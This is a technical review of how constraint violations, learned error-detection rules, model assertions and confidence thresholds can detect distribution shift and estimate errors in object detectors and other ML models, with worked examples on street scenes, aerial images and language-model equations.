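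The remaining experiments measured drift, meaning how far new data had moved from a reference dataset, and involved no model whose accuracy could fall. In one, each of the 15 people started with a single activity, and the researchers then switched one person at a time to a different activity. The violation score rose with the number of people who had switched, which was possible because the constraints had separate bounds for each person. A method without separate bounds missed the change, since the group as a whole was still doing a range of activities. In another experiment, constraints learned from half of one person's readings gave low scores on the other half and higher scores on other people's readings. On 16 synthetic datasets with a known amount of drift, the scores followed the true drift every time, while each of the three competing methods failed to do so on some datasets. These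 are good results for detecting a shift, but they don't show whether the shift reduces a model's accuracy.

### SQRL on three sets of street scenes

Naik and colleagues tested EfficientPS and the 252 rules learned from KITTI on images from KITTI, Cityscapes, and Cityscapes with heavy rain added by computer. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A box usually counts as a match if it has the right label and its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Lowering the confidence needed to draw a box generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its average over the classes.

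| Test images | Violations | Violations per image | People and vehicles per image | Violations per labelled object | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (200) | 1,561 | 7.80 | 4.9 | 1.59 | 44.23 |
| Cityscapes (500) | 7,673 | 15.34 | 18.8 | 0.82 | 56.15 |
| Cityscapes with rain (500) | 8,108 | 16.21 | 18.8 | 0.86 | 25.49 |

The object numbers are Cordts and colleagues' averages for the two datasets, and the violations per object are calculated from them. Naik and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions become less consistent with the training data on datasets with a different distribution. They don't claim that the violation count rises as mAP falls, and the counts in this table don't follow that pattern.

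### More violations with a higher score

From KITTI to Cityscapes, violations per image rose by 97%, but violations per labelled object fell by about half, because Cityscapes images contain many more objects. At the nominal rate of 0.72 violations per correct box, 18.8 correct boxes would produce 13.5 violations, so most of the 15.34 violations per Cityscapes image could have occurred without any mistakes by the model.

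The size of the fall is uncertain because the object counts don't come from the images that Naik and colleagues used. Their 200 KITTI images belong to a subset that, according to *EfficientPS*, includes inner-city as well as residential scenes, so it may be busier than KITTI as a whole. If these images contained 9.6 objects on average, the two datasets would have the same number of violations per object. Labelled objects are also only a substitute for the boxes the detector drew.

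The change of camera could also have added violations, because most of the rules have bounds in pixels. One rule requires the bottom edge of a large "person" box to lie between 407 and 764 pixels from the top of the image, a range that would fit KITTI images doubled in size to 768 pixels tall. Cityscapes images are 1,024 pixels tall, so at full size about a quarter of each image lies below the 764-pixel line. Even a correctly drawn large box would break the rule if the pedestrian's feet were in that area. It is unclear how Naik and colleagues scaled the Cityscapes images.

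The most important missing figure is how often correct boxes broke the rules on each test set. With it, readers could separate violations caused by the new streets and camera from those caused by the detector's mistakes. The researchers could have counted this because they already had the labelled boxes, which they needed to calculate mAP.

The rise in mAP is just as hard to interpret. Detectors normally do worse on an unfamiliar dataset, as the KITTI-trained detector in the earlier Waymo experiment did, and Naik and colleagues don't explain why this one improved by 12 points. EfficientPS models that were each trained and tested on a single dataset show a similar gap, with an average precision of 27.1% on KITTI and 38.3% on Cityscapes. That comparison uses a different version of the score, and the Cityscapes model had more training images, but it suggests that scores on the two datasets aren't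 comparable.

One reason is that a score depends on which objects are in the test images. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) describes lidar detectors that found a larger share of the objects as snowfall increased. Snow degrades lidar, so the increase must have come from the objects in the heavy-snow recordings, which seem to have been easier to detect. Scores also vary with conditions within a single dataset. Cordts and colleagues found that a segmentation network scored 3.8 percentage points higher on Cityscapes images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, probably because cloudy autumn light is softer.

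Labels differ as well. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports 1,722 faulty annotations in KITTI, including 1,195 wrong labels and 197 badly placed boxes. Most of the wrong labels involved "Don't Care", a category for regions the annotators left unclassified. The EfficientPS researchers drew their own outlines for the KITTI subset, so these faults may not affect the SQRL result. However, they treated objects they couldn't outline as background or as part of a crowd. A detector that finds one of these objects may lose points, depending on how the scoring handles such regions.

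Finally, mAP gives every class equal weight. With only 200 KITTI images, some classes probably have very few examples, so a few mistakes on a rare class, such as trucks, can move the score by several points.

### A much lower score with about as many violations

The comparison between dry and rainy Cityscapes avoids most of these problems, because adding rain to a photograph leaves the streets, objects and labels unchanged. The rain had to be artificial because Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record Cityscapes in heavy rain or snow. It came from the method in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), which tested six detectors on KITTI images with added rain. The rain affected all six strongly but erratically, because it hides some objects much more than others. In an earlier version of that work, *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness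 to Rain* (2019), detectors scored at least 12% worse in rain of 200 millimetres an hour than on the same images without rain.

EfficientPS did far worse than that minimum. Its mAP fell by 55%, while its violations rose by only 435, or 6%. Someone monitoring the count might not have noticed anything wrong. For example, if violations per image have a standard deviation of 10, the total for 500 independent images has a standard deviation of about 224. A rise of 435 is then less than two standard deviations, which is too small to trigger an alarm set to go off falsely in one batch out of a hundred.

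One possible explanation is that rain makes the detector miss objects. A missed object produces no box, so there is nothing to check. In fact, misses reduce the count, because the boxes that the detector no longer draws would have broken some rules. A count can therefore stay nearly the same while two large changes cancel out:

| Share of boxes lost in the rain | Change in violations per remaining box that gives a 6% rise in the count |
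|---|---|
| None | +6% |
| 20% | +32% |
| 40% | +76% |
| 55% | +135% |

The last row assumes that misses account for the whole fall in mAP. If rain removed 55% of the boxes at random, whether correct or not, precision would stay the same, and recall and mAP would both fall by 55%. But violations would also drop to about 7 per image, and the actual figure was 16.21. Misses alone can explain both the mAP and the violation count only if the lost boxes had broken almost no rules. More likely, the detector also drew more false or misshapen boxes, whose violations made up for those of the lost boxes. Naik and colleagues don't report the number of boxes or the precision and recall behind the mAP figures, so their results can't confirm either explanation.

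### Do detectors miss more objects in bad conditions?

Other studies show that missed objects are a large part of the problem but not all of it. The closest parallel to the artificial rain experiment is *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020), which also degraded the same images, but by compressing them. It broke down the errors of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, by type. At very low image quality, about half of the errors were missed objects. As quality improved, that share shrank and badly placed boxes made up more of the total.

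Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite a more extreme case. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. It missed 58.1% of the objects, but only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. Output rules would have had few wrong boxes to catch, and Taylor and colleagues note that nothing at run time shows that an object was missed.

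Results in real rain are more mixed. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows two of the detectors in clear weather and in rain. The last column gives the number of boxes drawn for every 100 real objects, calculated by dividing recall by precision.

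| Detector and class | Objects missed | Boxes that were wrong | Boxes per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, people | 45% → 58% | 25% → 28% | 73 → 59 |
| YOLO11m, cars | 24% → 26% | 15% → 24% | 89 → 97 |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 41% → 52% | 65% → 72% | 170 → 170 |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 19% → 21% | 52% → 74% | 167 → 303 |

Both detectors missed many more people in the rain. They missed only slightly more cars but drew many more false boxes for them. The number of boxes also bore little relation to the loss of accuracy. YOLO11m's average precision for people fell by 24%, and it drew 20% fewer boxes for them. Faster R-CNN's average precision for cars fell by only 8%, but it drew 82% more boxes for them. If each box had broken as many rules as before, YOLO11m's violation count for people would have fallen and Faster R-CNN's count for cars would have risen sharply.

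These figures are based on the assumption that the confidence threshold was the same in both conditions. The rainy images also came from a different dataset, so not every difference is due to the weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather (68.8% against 68.2%), which suggests the second dataset was easier in some respects.

Lidar detectors make the same combination of errors. According to *Sunshine to Rainstorm* (2024), rain adds dense clusters of false points and removes points from real objects, and detectors lose accuracy and recall. The false points make false boxes more likely, which a rule might catch, while the missing points can leave a car out of the output.

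The balance between misses and false boxes also depends on the confidence threshold that engineers choose. Taylor and colleagues set the threshold of another detector, YOLOv8x, on clear daytime images, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Lowering the threshold until it again missed no more than 20% produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. A violation count would have risen sharply, even though the detector was finding more of the real objects.

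### Making missed objects visible

The rules can still flag some missed objects. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) points out that a detector can miss an object by drawing no box, by drawing one with the wrong label, or by drawing one in the wrong place. In the last two cases there is still a box to check, and a truck labelled as a car may well break a rule on width.

The six statistics in SQRL's driving rules all describe individual boxes, so a rule needs a different statistic to catch objects with no box at all. A batch rule on the average number of boxes per image would respond directly to these misses, and it could use the same detector outputs. If rain cut the average from 15 boxes to 9, and the standard deviation was 10 boxes per image, a batch of 100 images would be enough to show the drop, which would be six standard errors. But the average would also fall if the car drove from a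 city centre into a quiet suburb.

*What's in the Black Box?* describes earlier methods that look for inconsistencies instead. If a pedestrian is detected in one video frame but not the next, or by only one of two neighbouring cameras, the detector has probably missed them in the other frame or view. These comparisons work on both quiet and busy streets. They fail when the detector misses the same object every time, which is quite possible in steady rain.

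### When the count tracks accuracy

For a model that gives one answer per input, the conditions can be written down exactly. Let e be the error rate, v_w the violation rate among wrong answers and v_r the violation rate among right answers. The overall violation rate is

V = e × v_w + (1 − e) × v_r.

If wrong answers break rules more often than right ones, and neither v_w nor v_r changes, then the violation rate V rises in a straight line with the error rate. Suppose wrong answers break a rule 21% of the time (v_w) and right answers 1% of the time (v_r). An error rate of 5% then gives a violation rate of 2%, and an error rate of 20% gives 5%. An engineer who knew v_w and v_r from labelled data could calculate the error rate from V.

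A shift can change how often right answers break the rule, or how often wrong answers do. A new camera might make right answers break it 4% of the time. With the error rate still at 5%, V would rise to 4.85%, and working backwards with the old rates would give an error rate of 19%. A shift might also add mistakes that don't affect the statistic. If the error rate rises from 5% to 20% and the new mistakes break the rule only 1% of the time, V stays at 2%.

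The flight data came close to the ideal. Every flight received one prediction, so the number of checks couldn't change with the model's performance. New daytime flights satisfied the constraints almost perfectly. The regularity that failed for overnight flights was one that a linear regression could easily have relied on, though a different model might not have.

For a detector, the formula applies to the boxes it draws, so e is the share of boxes that are wrong, or one minus precision. Even if v_w and v_r stay constant, the violation rate can reflect changes in precision but not in recall. Rain raised the share of people YOLO11m missed from 45% to 58%, but the share of wrong boxes rose by only three percentage points. With the violation rates in the example above, V would have risen from 6% to 6.6%.

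## Does a broken rule mean that the prediction is wrong?

A violation count describes a whole set of outputs, but a car's controller has to act on one box at a time. It therefore needs the probability that a box is wrong when that box breaks a rule.

Two numbers measure how well a rule detects errors. **Rule precision** is the share of violations that are wrong predictions, and **rule recall** is the share of wrong predictions that are violations. (A detector's own precision and recall measure how well it finds objects.) In Fariha and colleagues' sample of 1,000 flights, a high violation score had perfect precision but missed a few of the large errors.

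### Precision depends on the error rate

As before, let e be the model's error rate, v_w the violation rate among wrong predictions and v_r the violation rate among right ones. Rule recall is simply v_w. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

P(wrong | violation) = e × v_w / [e × v_w + (1 − e) × v_r].

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of wrong predictions for each right one:

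odds of an error after a violation = e/(1 − e) × v_w/v_r.

In the earlier example, v_w was 21% and v_r was 1%, so a violation multiplies the odds of an error by 21. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, then out of 10,000 predictions, 105 of the 500 wrong ones and 95 of the 9,500 right ones break the rule. Rule precision is then 105/200, or about 53%. For a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time, the same rule has a precision of less than 18%, because there are fewer errors to find and about as many false alarms.

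The table shows what different shifts can do to this rule.

| Situation | Error rate | Rule recall (v_w) | Right predictions that break the rule (v_r) | Rule precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Covariate shift: harder images, same kinds of mistake | 20% | 21% | 1% | 84% |
| Covariate shift: a new camera changes the size of boxes | 5% | 21% | 4% | 22% |
| Label shift: a tenth as many pedestrians, as many false boxes | 34% | 21% | 1% | 92% |
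| Changed labels: 15% of all predictions become wrong | 20% | 6% | 1% | 60% |

Precision rises in three of the four shifts because there are more errors, although the rule is no better at telling wrong predictions from right ones. In the last row, the model's outputs are unchanged, so the newly wrong predictions break the rule no more often than when they were right, and recall drops from 21% to 6%.

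When a rule has low recall, a prediction that satisfies it is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Without a shift, a prediction that satisfies this rule has a 4% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% before the check. After the change in labels, the chance is 19%, compared with 20% before the check.

A violation can even be a sign that the prediction is correct. In the earlier example of longer cars, 4.4% of the old detector's correct boxes broke the length rule, but only 0.3% of its wrong ones did.

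### One rule with a precision of 92%

To find the SQRL rules that best indicate errors, Naik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether an output was wrong from the list of rules it broke. The classifier gives each rule a weight, and violations of rules with large weights tend to go with errors. Unlike learning the rules, training the classifier requires labelled mistakes.

Their example is a rule about where people appear in the picture. Distant pedestrians look small and appear near the horizon, while nearby ones look larger and their feet are lower in the frame. For a "person" box of less than 4,172 square pixels, the rule requires a vertical position between 303 and 514 pixels from the top of the image. For the largest boxes, the range is 407 to 764 pixels, as mentioned earlier. Of the predictions that broke this rule, 92% were errors.

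This result is encouraging, but it comes from one rule chosen because it worked well. If all 252 driving rules had a true precision of 70% and 25 violations each, about two of them would reach a measured precision of 92% or more by chance. As with rules chosen on a validation set, a fair estimate requires new images.

Naik and colleagues also don't report how many violations the 92% comes from. If it was 11 errors in 12 violations, the 95% interval would run from 65% to 99%. They don't report recall either, so the rule might catch most of the detector's mistakes with pedestrians or hardly any.

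The most important missing number is the share of *all* "person" boxes that were wrong. If it was 10%, a violation multiplied the odds of an error by about 100. But in the rain tests of Mahin and colleagues, 72% of Faster R-CNN's "person" boxes were wrong. At that rate, a precision of 92% would mean that a violation multiplied the odds by only about 4.5.

Precision also depends on what counts as an error. Naik and colleagues show a box that covers almost two people. It counted as correct because it overlapped enough with the labelled box for one of them, but it broke a rule on aspect ratio because it was too wide for its height. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 110 tall, and the detector draws a box around it that is 100 wide and 110 tall. The overlap is half of the combined area, which is usually enough for a match. But the drawn box has a height-to-width ratio of 1.1,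 and the rule requires at least 1.2 for people low in the picture. The violation therefore counts as a false alarm, though under a stricter overlap threshold it would count as a detected error. Rules can thus find faults that a standard score ignores, and a precision based on that score may understate how useful they are.

### Hand-written checks

Before SQRL, engineers had measured the precision of handwritten checks. A model assertion is a short piece of code that uses a model's inputs and outputs to flag likely errors. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote six, each in at most 60 lines of code. For each assertion, they randomly sampled 50 flagged cases and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong.

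| Assertion flags a case when | Wrong outputs in 50 flagged cases |
|---|---|
| A news presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 50 |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| Camera and lidar detections disagree | 49 |
| A vehicle vanishes from a video and soon reappears | 48 |
| A vehicle appears in a video only briefly | 44 |

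With samples of 50, the 95% interval is 93% to 100% for a perfect result and 76% to 94% for the last row. The figures are still high, and most of them have a simple explanation. If the camera and the lidar disagree about whether there is a car, at least one of them must be wrong. Correct outputs almost never set off such a check, so v_r is close to zero and precision is high whatever the error rate. But a contradiction doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong.

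The models also performed poorly, which raises precision. One detector was trained on still photographs from MS-COCO and tested on finding vehicles in video of a street at night, where its mAP was 34.4. The television footage came from segments that its suppliers already knew were problematic.

Kang and colleagues showed that the assertions catch errors that an engineer would miss by reviewing only low-confidence boxes, though they did not measure recall. For each of the three video assertions, they took the ten errors in which the detector had been most confident. Some of these were at the 94th percentile of confidence, meaning that the detector assigned them higher confidence than 94% of its boxes.

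### Rules learned from a model's errors

Error detection rules combine the two approaches. People propose conditions that might accompany mistakes, and a program uses labelled examples of the model's errors to choose among them. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neural networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train journeys. One kind of condition is that the speed is higher than any in the training data for the predicted type of journey, as when a track classified as walking reaches 60 kilometres an hour. Another kind uses the answers of a second classifier.

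For each class, the program starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most errors in total. It may not add a condition that would make the rule discard enough correct predictions to lower the model's recall by more than a limit, ε. For example, with ε = 0.05, a recall of 0.70 may fall as low as 0.65. The system treats any prediction that meets at least one of the chosen conditions as a suspected error and discards it.

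Shakarian and colleagues worked out what discarding does to the model's own precision P and recall R for one class. If e is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are wrong, and V is the share that the rule flags, then

gain in P = V/(1 − V) × (rule precision − e).

So the model's precision improves only if flagged predictions are wrong more often than its predictions in general. Their formula for the cost simplifies to

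loss in R = R × v_r.

Without shift, discarding the predictions that break the rule from the start of this section would raise the model's precision from 95% to about 96% and lose 1% of its correct predictions. Because the rule flags only 2% of predictions, precision would reach only 97% even if every violation were an error. For a quantile rule, v_r should be close to δ if the model's correct predictions resemble the correct answers, so discarding violations would lose roughly a fraction δ of the model's recall.

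On the GPS tracks, the learned rules had a precision of 98.7% to 99.9% and a recall of 78% to 98% for three networks that were each wrong about a quarter of the time. Xi and colleagues learned the rules from the networks' training data. They also learned correction rules, which assign a new label to a suspected error. These helped far less, raising overall accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not at all for one network. If a journey is not a walk, there are still four other possibilities. A correction rule also relabels a track only if the new label is more likely to be right than the network's usual predictions of that class.

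In one experiment with a severe shift, Xi and colleagues left walking and driving out of the training data, then tested the networks on tracks that included both. The networks couldn't predict types they had never been trained on, so they misclassified every walk and every drive. The rules improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5% without any examples of the missing types.

### Aerial images in mixed weather

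Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) tested shift more fully in *Multiple Distribution Shift*. They trained six detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction in simulated drone images of a city, taken from directly above. Each detector was trained on 1,000 images with one kind of weather: clear, snow, dust, falling maple leaves, rain or fog. They then learned error detection rules for each detector from its own training images. The rules' conditions included the colours inside a bounding box and whether a pedestrian overlapped a vehicle. They tested the detectors, with and without the rules, on three sets of 1,000 images that mixed several kinds of weather.

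| Detector and test set | Detector's precision | Detector's recall | Wrong among all boxes | Wrong among discarded boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, set 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 65% | about 95% |
| Clear, set 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 84% | about 98% |
| Clear, set 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 50% | about 79% |
| Snow, set 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 41% | about 55% |
| Dust, set 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 41% | about 55% |
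| Maple leaves, set 1 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 40% | – |
| Rain, set 1 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 40% | – |
| Fog, set 1 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 44% | – |

The last column is rule precision, calculated from the other figures. For every 100 real objects in set 1, the clear-weather detector drew 77 boxes, 27 of them correct. Applying the rules left 40 boxes, 25 of them correct. The rules discarded 37 boxes, only two of which were correct. They removed about 70% of this detector's wrong boxes in set 1, 85% in set 2 and 54% in set 3.

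Rule precision was highest where the detector's error rate was highest, as Bayes' rule would suggest. It was also higher partly because the rules for the clear-weather detector were better at separating its wrong boxes from its right ones. In set 1, breaking a rule multiplied the odds that a box was wrong by about 9 for that detector, compared with less than 2 for the snow and dust detectors.

For the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors, the rules left precision and recall unchanged to two decimal places in all three test sets. If the rules had discarded the same proportion of correct and incorrect boxes, precision would have stayed the same but recall would have fallen. Since neither changed, the rules can have discarded no more than a few per cent of the boxes.

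The most likely explanation is that the detectors make different kinds of mistakes. The clear-weather detector was trained on images without leaves, snow or dust in the air, and it probably drew boxes around some of them. The conditions can catch errors such as a box with the wrong colours inside or a pedestrian on top of a car. The detectors trained in bad weather had learned to ignore at least one such disturbance, and their remaining mistakes may look more like real objects.

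Another possibility is that the rules missed errors that first appeared in mixed weather, because the program learned the rules from images that the detector had already been trained on. A condition that accompanies a new kind of mistake can look useless in those images. But the program learned the clear-weather detector's rules in the same way, so this can't explain the difference by itself. Settling the question would require knowing which conditions the program chose for each detector and how often they held in the test images.

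The size of the shift doesn't explain the pattern. The fog images were especially far from the mixed-weather ones on a standard measure of difference between image sets, but the fog detector gained nothing from its rules.

In set 1, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision to the level of the others, but discarding boxes can't recover objects that the detector missed. It still found only 25% of the objects, while the others found about half.

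### Recovering lost recall

Leiva and colleagues tried to recover missed objects by combining all six detectors. Their program first removes the predictions that the rules flag. It then accepts as many of the remaining predictions as it can, while limiting the number of objects given two different labels. Across 15 mixed-weather test sets, its F1 score was about 14% higher than the best single detector's.

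In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer type of detector, and the rule-based method no longer outperformed simpler methods. A vote in which the most common label wins had an average F1 of 0.64, and the two versions of the rule-based method had 0.63 and 0.64. The rules helped only when the researchers simulated an attack that made three detectors agree on the same wrong label. When the attack was applied to 90% of the objects, the better version scored 0.42 and the vote scored 0.35.

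The 2026 rules need no hand-written conditions. A detector represents each box as a list of 1,024 numbers. The program groups the lists from the training images to get three typical examples per class, then uses a new box's distances to these examples to estimate how likely the box is to be wrong. In the mixed-weather tests, the resulting error detectors' precision averaged 74%, ranging from 61% for the snow model to 88% for the clear-weather one. Their recall averaged only 19%, so they missed about four in five errors.

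These figures probably apply only to mislabeled boxes around real objects, because the researchers first used the correct answers to remove every box that matched no real object. Nobody could do that in actual use.

The new rules and the older hand-designed ones flagged almost entirely different boxes. In one test set, the new rules alone flagged 3,347 boxes, the older rules alone flagged 4,921, and both flagged 405, or 4.7% of the total. Discarding every box that either kind flagged lowered the combined system's F1 score, because the extra errors caught did not make up for the correct boxes lost.

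### Equations written by language models

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to text. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from 2024, turned mathematical word problems into equations, and a separate program solved them. Some of the conditions concern the form of the equations, such as how many there are or how deeply the operations are nested, and others concern how much ten answers to the same problem differ. Like a quantile rule, each condition checks whether a statistic lies between two bounds, but here a value *inside* the bounds is the sign of an error.

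The researchers learned the rules from a tenth of each of two collections of problems, DRAW-1K (algebra) and GSM-8K (school mathematics), and tested them on the rest. They also tried a much simpler check, which flags equations that the solver can't solve. Phi-3 got 25% of the DRAW-1K problems and 48% of the GSM-8K problems wrong. The last two columns are calculated from these error rates and the published F1 scores.

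| Check | Problems flagged | Wrong among those flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable equations, DRAW-1K | 13% | 100% | about 50% |
| Learned rules, DRAW-1K | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Unsolvable equations, GSM-8K | 21% | 100% | about 45% |
| Learned rules, GSM-8K | 31% | 85% | 55% |

The solver check has perfect precision because an unsolvable set of equations can't give the right answer, even on a new kind of problem. The learned rules did well on GSM-8K, but on DRAW-1K the answers they flagged were wrong only slightly more often than the average answer.

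Yang and colleagues used both checks together and sent the flagged problems to a stronger model, GPT-4o. In one test on DRAW-1K, it fixed 76% of the real errors but changed 7.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. False alarms therefore caused some errors as well as costing money. Using more types of condition raised recall from 60% to 75% but lowered precision from 76% to 49%.

The rules and the test problems came from the same collection each time, so the experiment does not test distribution shift. A simple test would be to learn the rules on GSM-8K and apply them to DRAW-1K.

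The precision also would not carry over to a stronger language model, even on the same problems. On GSM-8K, breaking a learned rule multiplied the odds of an error by about 6. If that factor stayed the same for a model that got 2% of the problems wrong, only about 11% of the answers that broke a rule would be wrong.

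## How can harmful shifts be told apart from harmless ones without labels?

A test on violation counts can show that a model's data have changed, but many changes do no harm, and engineers stop reading alarms that are usually false. This happened at Meta, where automatic systems retrain models on the latest data. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an alert that went off when a feature's completeness, the share of its values that aren't missing, fell by more than 30%. Most engineers silenced these alerts because so many were false alarms. Some found better thresholds by hand, but this took so much work that they eventually gave up on the method.

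Meta's models can use tens of thousands of features, and software bugs corrupt some of them almost every day. A model can often lose an unimportant feature and still predict as well as before. Features also fail together, because many record nearly the same thing, such as whether a user watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. One logging fault can therefore set off many alerts.

GATE, the system that Shankar and colleagues built instead, gives each day's data a single score. It computes six statistics for every feature: completeness, mean, standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the most common value, and how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It then measures how many standard deviations each statistic lies from its average over the previous week. GATE groups correlated features and averages the deviations within each group, so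 a hundred near-copies of a feature count no more than one. The score is the average distance between the day's group averages and those of the most similar earlier days with no known problem. Because GATE keeps past days separate, it can match a Saturday with earlier Saturdays, even if Saturday's data look nothing like Friday's.

To test GATE, the researchers worked with Instagram engineers to define a harmful day. A day counted as harmful if the model's loss (a measure of how far off its predictions are) rose too far above its weekly average, if its predicted click probabilities needed too large a correction, or if clicks fell too far. With the loosest limits, 33% of the days in one dataset and 59% in the other were harmful. With the strictest, 17% and 44% were. This definition covers more than a rise in the model's error, since people may click less for reasons unrelated to the model.

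At the threshold that caught 90% of the harmful days, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. It was 2.9 times as high in the dataset with fewer harmful days and 1.3 times as high in the other, where an alarm that went off every day would have had a precision of 44% to 59%. Each dataset covered only about a month, so the first contained between five and ten harmful days. GATE still needs some labels, because it has to be told which past days were harmful. This can be known quickly for clicks, which people make within moments, but a loan may take years to default.

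### Scoring a rule by whether the task fails

GATE doesn't account for how a program uses each feature. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses language models to read the program's code, infer its assumptions about the data, and write matching constraints.

Their invented example is a travel company that checks its bookings with constraints learned only from a sample of data. One night's data contain the location "GER" and the guest category 3, which break the constraints, although the company's programs can handle both. The only harmful change is that all the revenue figures are equal, and it passes every check. One program crashes because it divides by the standard deviation of those figures, which is zero.

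Chen and colleagues score each constraint by its failure precision, the share of its failures that coincide with task failures. If a constraint fails on eight past batches of data and the task fails on six of those eight, its failure precision is 75%. Failure precision is rule precision measured on whole batches instead of single predictions. PrismaDV uses the low-scoring constraints to improve its instructions to the language models.

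The score ignores batches that satisfy the constraint. Chen and colleagues argue that these batches provide little information, because if the task still fails, a different column may be the cause. Like rule precision, failure precision tends to be higher when failures are common.

The researchers tested PrismaDV on 60 tasks and five datasets, each with 25 deliberately corrupted batches. Its F1 score for predicting which batches would make a task fail was more than 26 points higher than those of the comparison methods. In this benchmark, a batch counts as harmful if it breaks an assertion in the task's code, so the outcome is always clear. A gradual loss of accuracy gives no such signal, so without new labels it has to be inferred from the model's behaviour on older, labelled data.

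### A violation rate that estimates the error rate

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a classifier's error from its confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled held-out data from the training distribution, known as source data. It sets a threshold t so that the share of source cases with a confidence below t equals the known error rate:

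P_source(confidence < t) = error rate on source data.

The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new cases below the same threshold, P_new(confidence < t).

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, and exactly 100 of its answers have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 250 of 1,000 new images, the estimated error rate is 25%.

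This is a one-sided quantile rule on confidence, with δ equal to the model's error rate. A rule with δ = 0.02 might have a lower bound of 0.40, and its violation rate might rise from 2% to 7%. The increase would show that confidence had fallen, but an engineer couldn't calculate the error rate from it. Setting δ to the known error rate makes the violation rate an estimate of the new error rate.

The estimate can be right even though many of the cases below the threshold are correct. What matters is that mistakes above the threshold are as numerous as right answers below it, because the two then cancel out. In this hypothetical example, they still do so after the images become blurred, but not when the images show kinds of animal that were absent from training:

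| Per 1,000 images | Held-out | Blurred | Unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, below the threshold | 60 | 180 | 130 |
| Right, below the threshold | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong, above the threshold | 40 | 70 | 250 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| True error rate | 10% | 25% | 38% |

Garg and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The best version of their method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet and 2.9 points on a new version of CIFAR-10, another collection of photographs. On four datasets with kinds of animal or object the model had never seen, it was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, and other methods did even worse.

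Newer methods have improved on this somewhat. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine methods with their own, FRAP, in 18 settings. Average thresholded confidence was off by about 8.5 points on average, the best of the other methods by 6.7 and FRAP by 6.5. FRAP sets its threshold in the same way, but instead of confidence it uses how well the model's predictions agree with a blend of those predictions and CLIP's. CLIP is a general-purpose network trained on images and captions. No method was best everywhere. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12 points, while averaging the model's confidence was off by only 2. With errors of this size, none of these estimates can reliably show whether a model's error has risen by more than, say, 3 points.

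### An alarm for rising error

An engineer may only need an alarm when the error rate rises too far, rather than the rate itself. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. This can be easier than the original task. If the first model is inaccurate mainly for one group of people, the second only has to identify that group.

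The second model's error predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. Using labelled source data, the researchers choose two thresholds: a true error above the first counts as high, and an input is flagged if its predicted error is above the second. They search for the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping mistaken flags below 20% of all flags.

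In use, the program can count flags but can't see which are mistaken. It relies on the inequality

share with high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake,

which holds because some high errors receive no flag. Amoukou and colleagues then assume that mistaken flags are no more common in the new data, averaged since monitoring began, than they were in the source data. This gives a lower limit on the share of high errors that needs no new labels.

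Suppose 10% of source cases have high errors, and the second model flags 6% of source cases, 5% correctly and 1% by mistake. If it flags 14% of the new cases, at least 13% must have high errors, more than the original 10%. The program also subtracts a margin for chance, wide enough that if the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the program checks.

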